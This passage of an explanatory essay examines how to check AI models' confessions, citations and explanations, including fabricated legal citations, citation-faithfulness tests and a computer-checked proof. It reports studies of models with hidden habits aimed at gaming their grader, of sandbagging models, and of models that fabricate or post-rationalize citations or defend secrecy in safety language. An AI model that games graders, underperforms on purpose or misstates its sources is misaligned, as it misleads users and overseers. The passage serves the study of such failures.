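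It also revealed that seven of nine models trained on harmful data disguised in code, a method attackers could use, had learned to comply with harmful requests, though it never mentioned the code.

A harder case was a model with 52 habits that all served one hidden aim, to score well with the program that graded it. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of the habits, up from two without it, but never stated the aim. An investigator would have had to infer the aim from the habits.

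The adapter's main fault is that it produces false confessions. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the original model, which had none of the implanted habits, it often reported habits from the training set. On two models that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, 33.0% of its responses mentioned sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on comparable models that did not sandbag. The researchers do not claim that the adapter gives a model introspection in the strict sense. Its reports give auditors leads to follow up with other tests.

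### How much checking better reports can save

Accurate self-reports reduce the work of checking. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 200 invoices wrong and reports 18 of them. The manager can go straight to those 18 instead of searching for them. But she can't tell from the report whether the other 182 invoices contain two errors or twelve, so she still has to check a sample of them.

The researchers needed outside evidence for the same reason. OpenAI can train a model to confess without knowing whether it misbehaved, but to measure the confessions' accuracy, it had to use tests in which it could recognise the misconduct. Li and colleagues got their correct answers from experiments on the model, and Shenoy and colleagues knew which habits their models had because researchers had put them there. Li and colleagues write that when the stakes are high, people must always validate a model's descriptions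 of itself with more rigorous methods.

A long record of accurate confessions could justify checking less, but someone would have to renew it whenever the developer retrained the model. It would also matter who kept the record, since the 4.4% figure is OpenAI's account of its own model. Shenoy and colleagues released their adapters and models, so outsiders could test them. In one preliminary study, *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* (2026), the investigators could easily lead a model into false reports, and it was equally easy with or without the adapter.

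## Whether cited sources exist, support the claim and were used

A confession is hard to check when the misconduct left no trace. A citation is easier to check because it points to a document outside the model. A reader can look up the document to see whether it exists and supports the claim, but this doesn't show whether the model used it.

| Question | Who can answer it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
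| Does the source exist? | Anyone who can search the right index | The source itself |
| Does it support the claim? | Anyone who can read and understand it | The source's text beside the claim |
| Did the model use it? | Someone who can rerun the model or has its logs | What the model opened, and how its answer changes when the source does |

The manager with 200 invoices needs to know whether the cited contract clause exists, whether it supports the agent's recommendation, and whether the agent used it, because an agent that did not rely on the clause may keep recommending payment after the clause changes.

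### Cases that do not exist

A lawyer's brief in *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*, a disability benefits appeal in Arizona's federal court, cited 19 cases. Magistrate Judge Alison Bachus ruled in August 2025 that 12 of them were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported", Cronkite News reported. Three did not exist, although each had a case number and the initials of a real Arizona judge.

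Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases. His entry for *Mavy* lists three invented cases, five false quotations and six misrepresentations of case law. Checking only that each case existed would have missed most of the brief's faults.

The court in *Mavy* raised the problem itself, in a July 2025 order telling the lawyer to justify the citations, for instance by submitting copies of the cases. Asking for copies is a good test because someone who has read a decision can usually produce it. The lawyer admitted that the brief cited fake AI-generated cases and blamed an attorney assigned to prepare it, whom the law firm Ropes & Gray describes as a contract writer. Bachus sanctioned the lawyer anyway for failing to verify the citations. According to Charlotin, the court later reversed all the sanctions but reinstated two on other grounds.

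An Arizona appeals court also imposed sanctions for citing invented legal authorities in *Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka*, a dispute over a will. Kiowa County Press quotes Judge Brian Furuya's opinion, which rejected lack of ill intent as a defence.

Invented cases are unusually easy to catch because a legal citation identifies a particular decision and both sides can search the same published records. The opposing lawyer has good reason to search them, and the judge should read a case before relying on it. Still, a New York judge warned that these errors waste the opponent's and the court's time and money, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

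Reviewers of scientific papers have less to gain from finding a fake reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them.

### What the count of court cases leaves out

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases in October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total was 2,334 by 23 November. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and does not consider invented citations a major problem.

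The database can't show how often these errors happen because it doesn't record how many filings courts received. It also generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out mere allegations, decisions that mention AI only in passing, and errors that nobody noticed. US court records are easier to search than most, which partly explains the large US share. A separate British tracker, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 in October by counting suspected as well as confirmed cases.

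Software can find some of the errors that courts miss. The simplest citation checkers extract each reference from a document, search for it in an index and flag any they can't find. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court had not established whether the plaintiff's brief contained invented material. PelAIkan, a checker built by Charlotin, found at least two instances, along with several misrepresentations.

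A failed search does not prove that the model invented the source. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that 2.1% to 15.5% of citations led to unreachable pages, depending on the model. One model cited a national climate report at a US government web address that had closed months earlier. A database can also list a source that does not exist. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer cited a nonexistent case that had come from the legal database Bloomberg Law, and the court declined to impose sanctions.

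### Real sources that do not support the claim

A program can check in seconds whether a cited case exists, but someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the claim. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had revised the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a correction. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases.

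To measure how often cited sources support the claim, Seo and colleagues asked each of ten models that could search the web the same 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from medicine to personal finance. They then downloaded the cited pages and had another model, GPT-4o mini, compare each page with the sentence that cited it. Of the 761,495 citations they could assess, 30.6% misrepresented the source. In most of these, the claim had no basis in the page.

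They also rated whether each source suited the question and found 27.1% unsuitable, such as a personal blog cited in answer to a medical question. The models that reported their sources accurately tended to choose worse ones. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%.

Since answers often contain several citations, most had at least one that failed. When the researchers also counted sources whose purpose did not fit the question, the share ranged from 71.3% to 96.1%, depending on the model. Readers may not be able to tell from the answer itself that a citation has failed. For example, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's models accurately cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing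 blogs that mostly did not support the models' claims.

GPT-4o mini's judgements agreed well with human annotators' on samples of 200 citations. Seo and colleagues call their failure rates conservative, because many of the pages they could not download were forum posts, which are often unsuitable sources. That reasoning is weaker for the 30.6% figure, because the judge would wrongly label content as invented if the page had changed since the model read it or the downloading program had missed part of the text.

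### When the source supports the wrong answer

A citation can support what the model wrote even though the answer is wrong. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February. They used 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages, written each day from that day's BBC News articles. The best chatbot answered 95.6% correctly, but all six did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%.

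A Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the model answered from English-language sources, which gave 10–12%. Anyone who checked the answer against one of those sources would have found the figure there. Across all languages, 71.5% of errors came from finding the wrong source or no useful source, rather than from misreading the right one.

Chatbots that cited sources more often were not reliably more accurate either. Gemini 3 Pro cited a source in 84.7% of its answers, the lowest rate of the six, and got 93.7% right. GPT-5 cited one in 97.8% and got 85.0% right. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a connection, but the presence of links alone is not a good reason to trust an answer more. The Gemini models' links were also harder to check in bulk because they went through a redirect that the researchers' software could not follow to the original page.

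### Tracing an error through several agents

Deep research systems divide the work of writing a long report among several agents. Some search the web, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final text. A fact can get separated from its citation at any of these steps.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested three open-source systems on 20 research requests. They measured citation recall, the share of statements needing a citation whose cited sources actually supported them. It was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. They then traced each faulty sentence back through the system:

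1. Compare the sentence with the material that the agent writing it had received.
2. If that material does not support the sentence, or the agent used uncited material or dropped a necessary citation, that agent introduced the error.
3. Otherwise, move to the agent that supplied the material and repeat the comparison, until an error or the original web page turns up.

In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. The note-writing agents made mistakes in 70.8% of their sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator, but many of their sentences never reached the final report. Someone who tested each agent separately might have tried to fix the note-writing agents instead of the orchestrator.

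Low citation recall can reflect faulty citations as well as invented claims. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were claims that the material did not support, and the rest were citation problems. By contrast, 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors were unsupported claims, and it often cited a source for a precise statistic that the source did not contain. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of a web page, so a reader who followed the citation would have found only the system's own account.

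Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes to AI-Q. One replaced the notes with extracts from the web pages, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each raised citation recall from 64.5% to nearly 70% on a larger set of 50 requests. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the true improvement could be considerably smaller.

The researchers had logs of the pages each system retrieved, so they could discard invented web addresses and compare claims with the text the agents had received, without downloading the pages again. A user with only the finished report could not do this.

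### Answering from memory and citing afterwards

A model may write a correct answer from memory and then attach a source that fits it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their example, a model that learned the capital of Germany in training can answer "Berlin" without relying on the documents it was given, then cite one that contains the answer. The citation is correct and looks the same as one from a model that took the answer from the document.

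Some systems always write an answer first and then search for sources to attach. A log can show that the system opened a document only after answering, in which case the document can't have influenced the answer. If the system had the document from the start, the log shows only that the system could have used it.

Models can also answer many questions without a source. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, the chatbots still got 51–61% of the news questions right, although the events happened after their training. Random guessing among five options would have scored 20%. A correct answer with a supporting citation therefore doesn't show that the model needed the source.

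Wallat and colleagues suggest two ways to test whether it used one. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or reach it by another route. If someone adds irrelevant material, the citation should stay the same. They ran the second kind of test as follows:

1. Give the model a question and five passages, and record its answer and citations.
2. Copy a few words from a cited statement into a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
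3. Ask the question again with the altered passage included.
4. See whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

The copied words were usually just a name or a short phrase, so they did not justify changing the citation. Command R+, a model built to answer with citations, cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

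Wallat and colleagues summarise this result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. That figure is easy to misread because the test measured how often planted words attracted a citation, not how many of the model's ordinary citations were added after the fact.

### What the added control changed

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

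The original study did not measure how often the model would have cited the altered passage without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan added a control run to find out, and subtracted its result:

$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

The table shows the range across the four datasets.

| Passage that received the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them |
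|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for the question but not cited | 2.9–14.8% | 0% |
| Taken from a different question | 2.2–10.8% | 0–0.9% |
| Already cited for another sentence, counting a citation anywhere in the answer | 78.9–89.6% | 100% |

The control changed nothing for passages that the model had not cited. Removing the planted words restored the original input, and because the model was set to give the same answer to the same input, it again left the passage uncited.

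In the control, without the planted words, the model always cited the passages that it had already cited, so rates of 79–90% with those words are not proof of widespread post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the original claim, planting the words raised the rate by 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points. Wallat's 55% also includes only citations for the original statement, so the control does not account for it.

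The main test, which used retrieved but uncited passages, gave rates of 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on the three Wikipedia-based question sets and 2.9% on the set based on other web pages. These rates are far below Wallat's 57%, but the control can't explain the difference because its rate was zero. The studies used different models, and Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the original statement reappeared in the second answer. Neither study gives a general rate for language models.

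Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may have been following instructions badly rather than citing a source for something it remembered. They had told it to answer using only the passages, and the altered passage contained words from the claim. They did not check the cases by hand to see which explanation fitted. Either way, the test shows that a few matching words can move a citation to a passage that does not answer the question.

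A model that passes the test may still have answered from memory. Changing the fact in the cited document tests this more directly, but it can fail to detect that the model used the document. If the model draws on both its memory and the document, removing the document may leave the answer unchanged.

Training models to answer correctly did not noticeably improve their citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully, and one did three percentage points worse on one dataset. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so it may have missed smaller improvements. Since the agents' rewards did not depend on their citations, Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model during training when its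 citation follows planted words.

Some evidence from inside a model also suggests that citing and answering are partly separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied a model with 8 billion parameters as it answered simple factual questions. Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on the same name appearing in both the question and the document. When they strengthened the parts of the model involved in citing, it supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and the accuracy of its answers barely changed.

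### Two disputed discoveries

In September 2026, two disputes raised the opposite possibility, that an AI company's system had drawn on unpublished work without crediting it.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's credit for the solution. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at its competitor Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. A computer check confirmed that the proof is correct, but it doesn't show where the method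 came from.

The same month, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than the company suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

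Similar results are weak evidence of copying, because two groups working on the same problem or searching the same databases can reach the same result independently. Several kinds of record would help more:

- Dated drafts and prompts would show what the outside researchers knew and when they gave it to a company's tool.
- Training records would show whether their conversations went into the model.
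- Access logs would show whether company staff opened those conversations.
- The full instructions to the agents, including any changes during the run, would show whether a person suggested the method or told the agents where to look.

The instructions would be most relevant to Mestre's suspicion. They would also matter in Buckmaster's case, as would OpenAI's internal messages about when and why it chose its approach.

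A company could also repeat the search with a copy of the model saved before the outside researchers shared their work. If that copy found the same result from the same instructions, the model could find it without their conversations. A failure would prove much less, because a search by thousands of agents may not succeed every time.

The companies hold most of these records, so a summary they prepared would be another self-report. An outside examiner would need the original logs and some way to detect changes, such as copies someone else had kept since before the dispute. Even complete logs might not settle Buckmaster's claim, because a mathematician who hears in conversation that a particular method is working has learned something valuable and may leave no record of having heard it.

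## Why an account is needed even when it must be checked

The argument for external checking starts from the premise that nobody can judge an actor's conduct without an account of it. Other records can seem to make that account unnecessary. Dated drafts, prompts and logs might settle the disputes over the two discoveries better than anything the companies say. The manager with 200 invoices might likewise decide to ignore the agent's half-page report and work from the contract, the delivery notes and the log of files the agent opened.

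### What the report adds to the files

If the agent had returned only a list of 200 payments to make, the manager would not have a specific claim to test, a guide to where to look, reasons a supplier could dispute, or a commitment that later evidence could show to be false.

A log can show that the agent opened a delivery note, but not what it was checking for. If the agent reports that it compared quantities line by line, but it approved an invoice for twelve crates when ten were delivered, the manager has reason to doubt the report. Without the report, the manager couldn't tell whether the agent had made a mistake or had only ever compared order numbers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that checking an AI system's judgement becomes practical when someone writes it out as separate claims, each with its evidence and limits. But this wouldn't show that the model had used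 the reasoning written down.

The manager also learns from the report to start with the disputed invoice. People who have to decide for themselves where to look often choose badly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing AI agents. They tested the agents' work and looked over the results, but did not gather the evidence that would have revealed a hidden fault. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. However, a report can't guide the manager to something it leaves out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors can find important choices that an agent did not point out to the user, such as an assumption it made when its instructions were incomplete.

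The person affected by the decision also needs the account. Suppose the agent refuses an electrician's invoice. If the company gives her no reason, she can only complain or resubmit the invoice. If the company says she billed more hours than the contract allows, she can reply that the site manager approved the extra hours.

Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes what happens without such grounds. In March 2025, the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of those it identified. The press reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government did not show the students its evidence or grounds. It first cited a 1952 immigration law, and later only a criminal-records check. Pamuk argues that the public could not question the policy without knowing its details.

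Finally, like the letter that auditors must obtain from a company's management, the agent's report puts a statement on record. If the agent says it recommended paying an increase because of a contract clause, and next month recommends the same increase under a contract without that clause, the manager has reason to doubt its explanation. She has to save the original explanation, because the agent may give a different reason if she asks again. If the explanation is false, any consequences fall on the company that relied on the agent or the developer that sold it, not on the agent itself.

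### Proven accuracy without explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical AI systems do not need to explain themselves if tests have shown they are accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was wrong. London concludes that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain could leave diseases undiagnosed.

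He would restrict each system to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, compare it with standard care in trials and keep auditing it. He therefore relies heavily on external checks, though he rejects the need for an account.

One of London's examples is a neural network that, as Rich Caruana and colleagues reported, ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was accurate, but only because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed less care would have put those patients in danger. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network had correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that hospitals should test a system on the exact decision they want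 it to make. This works if the hospital has defined the decision correctly. If it hasn't, a doctor who sees that asthma lowers a patient's risk score could notice the mistake.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, accepts London's aim of better outcomes but argues that this aim usually favours explanation. People often make the final decision, and they may use an accurate system badly. In one experiment he cites, people used an AI system that was 86% accurate to help them judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They scored 53.9%, compared with 55.5% without it, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters did worse and put in less effort with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate.

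Buijsman argues that explanations would help people decide when to follow a system, and later help them challenge and correct its mistakes. The two experiments show only that accuracy is not enough. He acknowledges that common methods of explaining AI outputs have brought little or no improvement, but explanations designed to make an answer easier to check have reduced overreliance in a few studies.

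He also concedes that there is no outcome-based argument against an unexplained system that still produces better results. He proposes keeping such systems away from decisions that people need explained. He describes a health insurer whose AI system approves the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without its help. Anyone whose claim is refused can then get reasons from the person who refused it. The manager could similarly let her agent approve routine invoices and have a clerk decide the others without seeing its recommendation.

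### Explanations composed afterwards

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, raises a different objection. When someone asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. If it has no access to the calculations behind the answer, the explanation cannot reflect them. Sarkar calls such an explanation an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe. He gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases.

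Experiments on whether a model has this access have had mixed results so far. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations help observers predict the models' behaviour, but an explanation could do that without drawing on the calculations behind a particular answer. Models trained to describe their own calculations do better, so it is probably too strong to say that models cannot have this access. But Sarkar's doubt still applies to an ordinary agent explaining one past decision.

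But much of an account's value does not depend on introspection. The manager can use the log to check the agent's statement that it opened all 200 invoices, no matter how the agent produced that statement. Sarkar himself thinks such texts can promote critical thinking. He suggests that a model asked to explain an answer should say that it cannot, then offer arguments for and against the answer.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, also propose treating models' explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. They say these explanations can help people audit and contest automated decisions, but are not enough alone when a system makes high-stakes decisions without human involvement. They also say nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Although this is in tension with their proposal, the two are compatible if the reader can test the argument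 on its merits. If the contract permits the price increase, the manager can safely approve it even if the clause played no part in the agent's recommendation.

Nguyen and colleagues hold in *Follow the Norm* that a forum may judge an account as offered, even if the model composed it afterwards. This is reasonable when the forum wants to know whether a decision was justified, but it is not enough when the forum wants to know the motive. If a supplier suspects that the agent rejects firms for being foreign, citing a valid clause won't satisfy them, because the agent might have overlooked the same clause for a local firm.

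Their experiment also shows how an account can mislead a forum that judges it without checking it. Models trained on self-interested rules sometimes defended keeping secrets with phrases associated with safety, such as "setting boundaries". A forum that saw only one of these justifications might think it responsible.

### Whether explanations make people less careful

A well-written account could do harm if it leads people to skip the check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

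Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with hard maths, physics and chemistry problems. They recruited high school graduates who knew the subjects but probably couldn't solve the problems, and showed each of them eight AI answers, half of them wrong. Five groups of 25 saw different material with the answers:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
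|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only for one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of four or even seven points could easily be due to chance.

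Participants were poor judges of which text described the model's reasoning. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They said the same in 56.5% of cases about the reasoning the first model had actually written.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 320 people predicted whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and most also saw an explanation. People followed the AI significantly more often when its prediction came with a neutrally worded explanation, but their accuracy did not detectably change. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

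Other experiments found that explanations help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, and some of the radiologists had help from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis without a proper explanation, and 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. The benefit of seeing the reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but not when they compared only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

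The format mattered most when GPT-4 was wrong. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time, about as often as the unexplained diagnosis. Radiologists given a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, followed the top one 80.0% of the time, so giving people alternatives doesn't always make them more careful.

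In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations helped people with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People agreed with correct AI answers 89.2% of the time when they saw explanations, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the answer. They also recovered from the AI's mistakes 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% without explanations.

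These results probably differ partly because some readers could check the explanations and others could not. An LSAT question contains the text needed to test an argument, and radiologists had the scans and their training. Palod's participants were chosen because they could not verify the answers, and a student's study habits and family background do not determine whether the student will pass. If this is right, the agent's account helps the manager most when it points to a clause she can read, and is most likely to mislead her when it describes the agent's motives.

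### Where an account is necessary

Nobody needs an account to judge a result they can verify completely. A computer can check a formal proof without any information about how someone found it. Staff who recount the goods and redo all 200 matches don't need the agent's report to know which matches are right, but they might still need it to learn what else the agent did, such as sending a supplier the company's price list.

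Proven accuracy can be enough to justify using a system for many similar cases if the correct answers eventually become known. But for some tasks, they never do. If an agent recommends one of two suppliers for a five-year contract, the company will never learn how the other would have performed, so the manager has to judge the recommendation by the reasons for it.

Questions of intent usually need an account as well. The manager can test whether a supplier's name affects the agent's recommendations without asking the agent anything, but she has far too many possible influences to test them all. The agent's stated reason gives her one to start with. Tests of a system's behaviour may not show what its developer meant it to do.

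An account is most needed when a decision about a person is contested. Someone who loses a visa or a payment should be able to answer the case against them, even if the decision was correct. The account does not have to come from the model, and at Buijsman's insurer an employee gives it. Pamuk wants governments to justify their systems as a whole, by standards set through politics, because telling an applicant to keep more money in the bank lets them comply with a decision but not question it. In the electrician's case, the company owes her a reason it is prepared to defend, and a paragraph from the agent counts as one only if someone at the company takes responsibility for it.

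## Ways to check a model without taking its word

The manager with 200 invoices can check her agent without relying on its report by examining its results, its actions, its behaviour on altered inputs, or the calculations inside the model. She would need different materials for each check and would learn different things from it.

| Check | What goes in | What it can establish | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
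| Checking the result | The output and a definition of a correct one | Whether the output is correct | The definition is wrong, or nobody can write one |
| Outside logs | A record that the agent cannot alter | What the agent did | Actions that nobody logged, and the reasons for any action |
| Counterfactual tests | The model, and inputs that differ in one feature | Whether that feature affects the output | Features that nobody can change on their own |
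| Reading internal activity | The numbers inside the model as it works | Which concepts the model represents | Whether a concept caused the output |

### A proof that a computer checked

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. If it accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

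The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and produced the same file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two separate tools compared the theorem Alpöge proved with the one in Mathlib.
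4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

None of these steps relies on Alpöge's or Claude's account of the argument. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the proof file and the log of each check, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. The fastest checker took less than four minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, since an author could cheat by adding an axiom that assumes the result. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) tells readers of AI-generated proofs to look for this trick.

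Claude helped run some of the checks on its own proof. Sutherland and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Rubinstein describes his checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This is a small concern, because ordinary programs produced the results, and other people can rerun those programs without Claude.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

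People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem holds that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Lean accepts the two lines as a meaningful statement. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the two-line statement is false.

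That mistake would show up, because no proof of a false statement would pass. A statement that is true but weaker than the advertised one is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

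The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in this respect because its statement is short and mathematicians had vetted it before anyone had a proof. By contrast, the formal statement of the theorem classifying the finite simple groups, a kind of algebraic structure, depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions carefully.

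The manager would have the same problem if she wrote a program that matched invoices with delivery notes by order number alone.

A proof checker can also be faulty. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became very good at finding them. Running several separately written checkers helps because a bug in one will hopefully be absent from the others, but it would not help against a flaw in Lean's logic, which they all implement. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker that accepted the Riemann proof and comes with a proof, relative to standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false statement.

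### What a correct proof leaves open

A valid proof does not show how anyone found it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, and it gives a timeline, compiled by Claude, of the work from 6 October to 16 November. Both the credit and the timeline are self-reports, and the kernel's check of the proof is no evidence for or against either. Similarly, the computer check of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof could not settle who had thought of the method.

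The proof's text is a poor record of how it was discovered. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original length. Rubinstein found that it proves exactly the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it.

People also knew the proof was correct before they understood it. According to Maier, nobody could explain the whole proof on 22 November, including Alpöge. Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still depends on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. A reader who wants to know why the theorem is true still needs someone to explain it.

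### Logs that the agent cannot alter

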